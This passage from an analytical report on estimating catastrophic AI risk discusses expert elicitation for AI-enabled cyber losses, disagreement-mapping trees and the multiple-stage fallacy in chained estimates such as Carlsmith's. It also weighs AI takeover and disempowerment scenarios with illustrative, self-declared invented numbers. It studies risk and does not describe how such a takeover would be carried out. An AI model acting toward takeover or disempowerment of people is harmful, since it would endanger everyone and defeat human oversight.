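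The researchers first estimate the factors for attackers without AI, using case studies and crime data. They then link the factors to benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. Experts estimate what each factor would be if a given benchmark task were the hardest one the attackers' AI could do. The experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. A computer then draws thousands of combinations from these ranges to produce a distribution for the total.

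Producing these estimates takes a lot of work. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, and then revise them after a discussion. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. A human expert then looked for implausible answers.

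With the AI available in October 2025, expected losses were higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing. They were lower for ransomware attacks on large companies and for espionage by elite state groups. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's estimate that AI tools would hinder these attackers. The language model also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages, so part of the apparent fall does not reflect AI's effect on attackers.

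The human experts and the language model both estimated the ransomware scenario, and their results show how errors multiply. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the model's. By this report's calculation, multiplying three quantities that are each 70% too low gives a total about 1/37 of the correct value.

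The human experts also disagreed with each other, and a few very large estimates raised their average above most of the individual estimates. Someone who saw only the average would not know this. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and offer them for other experts to correct.

One small test suggests that experts examine such numbers critically. The researchers gave a reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. But the test involved only one person, in a field with plenty of past attacks to compare the numbers against. A reviewer would have much less to check a falsified probability of AI takeover against.

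Murray and colleagues want to support statements such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in annual damage", which would be a point on an exceedance curve. Their distributions instead describe uncertainty about the *average* annual loss. An average of $100 million could mean $100 million every year or $10 billion once a century. The researchers acknowledge that their method probably underestimates extreme losses, the part of the curve that matters most for the worst disasters, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

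### Mapping disagreements

Other researchers have used diagrams to find out why people's estimates differ. Around 2021, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR, began to map the main hypotheses in the debate, from how AI might reach human level to whether people could correct its goals, and how these hypotheses depend on each other. The main result was the map, along with software that let people enter their own probabilities.

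A simpler tool came out of AI Safety Camp, a research programme, in 2026. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* describes a website where users choose a danger, such as human extinction, and a time frame, such as 30 years. They then work through a tree of questions. For each possible answer, they enter its probability and the chance of the danger if that answer is true. The questions are whether AI makes the danger worse, whether most of the danger comes from one AI or several, whether that AI has any internal model of the harm, and whether it expects the harm to happen.

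The risk at each fork is a weighted average of the risks on its branches. If someone thinks there is an 80% chance that AI makes extinction more likely, with a 10% risk in that case and a 1% risk otherwise, the total risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%, or 8.2% (this report's example).

The site can also compare two people and find the questions that divide them most. In Herrington's illustration, person A puts the risk from a world with several powerful AIs at 10%, and person B puts it at 15%. If A adopted B's figure, A's total would rise by 2.2 percentage points. This implies that A gives such a world a 44% probability, since 0.44 × 5 is 2.2. Agreeing on one question can also push the totals further apart. If A is more pessimistic than B overall but more optimistic on this question, accepting B's answer raises A's total further above B's.

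Drawing the tree also helped its makers. They had not thought much about AI systems that mean well but make catastrophic mistakes. They had to consider this possibility at one fork in the tree, and came to think it much more likely than they had before.

Readers objected to the choice of forks. Some thought it irrelevant whether an AI expects the harm, and wanted questions about how fast AI will improve, whether current alignment techniques will work, and whether governments will agree to a ban. A participant in the same project makes a related criticism in *are we locked into p doom*. In the version the group built together, the branch on what AI can do had a dozen subdivisions, while the branch on outside conditions, such as government policy, had two. Anyone who used the tree would inherit the group's much greater focus on what AI can do.

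The site comes with worldviews for prominent people, but an AI system generated them from public statements, and those people have not endorsed them. Growiec and Prettner's four components also lack values from experts. Several detailed frameworks for thinking about AI catastrophe exist, but very few experts have supplied values for them.

### When long chains mislead

Dividing an event into steps can also bias the answer. In a review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, a blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog divided the route to disaster into five stages:

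- People build superintelligent agents (90%).
- Ordinary training fails to align them (30%).
- More advanced alignment methods fail too (30%).
- No alarming near miss leads people to shut the systems down (40%).
- The systems are able to kill or disempower everyone (80%).

The product is 2.6%. Max Harms, who works with Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that this reasoning is an example of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People who make this mistake don't revise their estimates for later stages enough after imagining that the earlier ones have gone badly. They forget that disaster could happen without some of the stages. They also tend to choose moderate probabilities, so almost anything looks unlikely once it is divided into enough stages.

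The first point can make a large difference. Suppose there is a 75% chance that alignment is easy and a 25% chance that it is hard, and that each of the two approaches fails 10% of the time if it is easy and 90% of the time if it is hard. Each approach then has a 30% chance of failure overall, as in the blogger's list. But if the first one fails, alignment is probably hard, so the second has a 70% chance of failing too. By this report's calculation, the total rises from 2.6% to 6%.

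Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the objection and answered that each figure already took the earlier failures into account. The blogger's other answer was that people also make the opposite mistake, accepting a vivid story without noticing how many things have to go wrong. Both answers are reasonable, and logic can't settle whether 30% is too low for the third stage, which is a question about alignment research. The second part of the objection seems stronger to me because the five stages leave out people who deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe. The blogger separately gave that danger a probability of 8%, about three times the result of the whole chain.

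Harms also shows that a chain can exaggerate danger. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity must survive it every year. Someone who gives each year a cautious-sounding 99% chance of survival ends up with a 63% chance of disaster over the century. The direction of the bias depends on whether the chain leads to catastrophe or to safety, so it is useful to build both chains and check whether their probabilities add up to 100%.

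The best-known estimate of this kind comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose 2022 report divided the route to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. Carlsmith gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, for an overall probability of about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. Raising the first five figures to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, an increase of at most 12 percentage points each, would double the original 5% to about 10% (this report's calculation).

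Reviewers who filled in the same six steps arrived at totals from far below 1% to more than 75%. The six-step form therefore doesn't force a low answer, though critics suspected that it had pushed the estimate down. It also makes it easy to see where the reviewers disagreed.

This is also the main reply to the complaint that detailed models need too many guesses. Someone who answers "5%" must also have made guesses about whether people will build dangerous systems, whether alignment will fail and whether anyone will notice in time, but nobody can see or correct those guesses if the answer is only a number.

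The reply is good but incomplete. Murray and colleagues point out that an expert who judges a whole event may be drawing on experience of routes that no list includes, and may overlook those routes when judging each step separately. Different experts may also imagine different versions of a step, so that their combined answer describes no possible world. It is therefore useful to estimate the total both directly and step by step. If someone's direct estimate is 20% and their chain of steps gives 3%, they have either left out a route or misjudged a step, and they would not have found this out from either number alone.

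### A minimal set of inputs

Few modellers can ask nine experts for 50 estimates each. A more realistic aim is to add five inputs to each scenario's probability: severity, the chance of recovery, the distribution of harm, timing, and confidence. The next table gives these inputs for the three-event example, using values invented for this report.

| | Industrial accident | Coup carried out with AI | Takeover that kills everyone |
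|---|---|---|---|
| Probability within ten years | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Severity | 1,000 deaths | 1 million deaths | 8 billion deaths |
| Chance of recovery | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| Who is harmed | Workers, neighbours and the developer | One country | Everyone |
| Timing | Any year | Any year | Years nine and ten |
| Confidence (plausible range) | 5% to 20%, from accident records | 0.2% to 4%, from a few past cases | 0.0001% to 0.5%, from argument alone |

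The chance of recovery changes the choice between the three programmes again. If 5% of coups lead to a permanent dictatorship, coups carry a 0.05% chance of permanent loss, five times the chance from a takeover. Coup prevention would reduce the total chance of permanent loss from 0.06% to 0.015%, while takeover prevention would hardly change it. Someone who cared about every kind of permanent loss would therefore choose coup prevention, even though takeover prevention would be the choice if only extinction mattered.

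The distribution of harm affects which incentives will work. Tan considers liability most useful for survivable failures, so it suits the accident better than the takeover. A coup is harder to classify because the people behind it expect to gain from it.

Whether a measure would arrive soon enough depends on when the risk occurs. A national inspection system that took five years to set up would come too late for half of the accident risk but in time for all of the takeover risk. A one-year delay in AI development would push half of the takeover risk beyond year ten, so someone reading a ten-year forecast could think the delay had prevented risk that it had only postponed.

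The confidence in each estimate indicates where research would help most. The range for accidents spans a factor of four, and the range for takeovers spans a factor of 5,000. Across the takeover range, a takeover accounts for anywhere from 8,000 expected deaths, fewer than a coup does, to 40 million.
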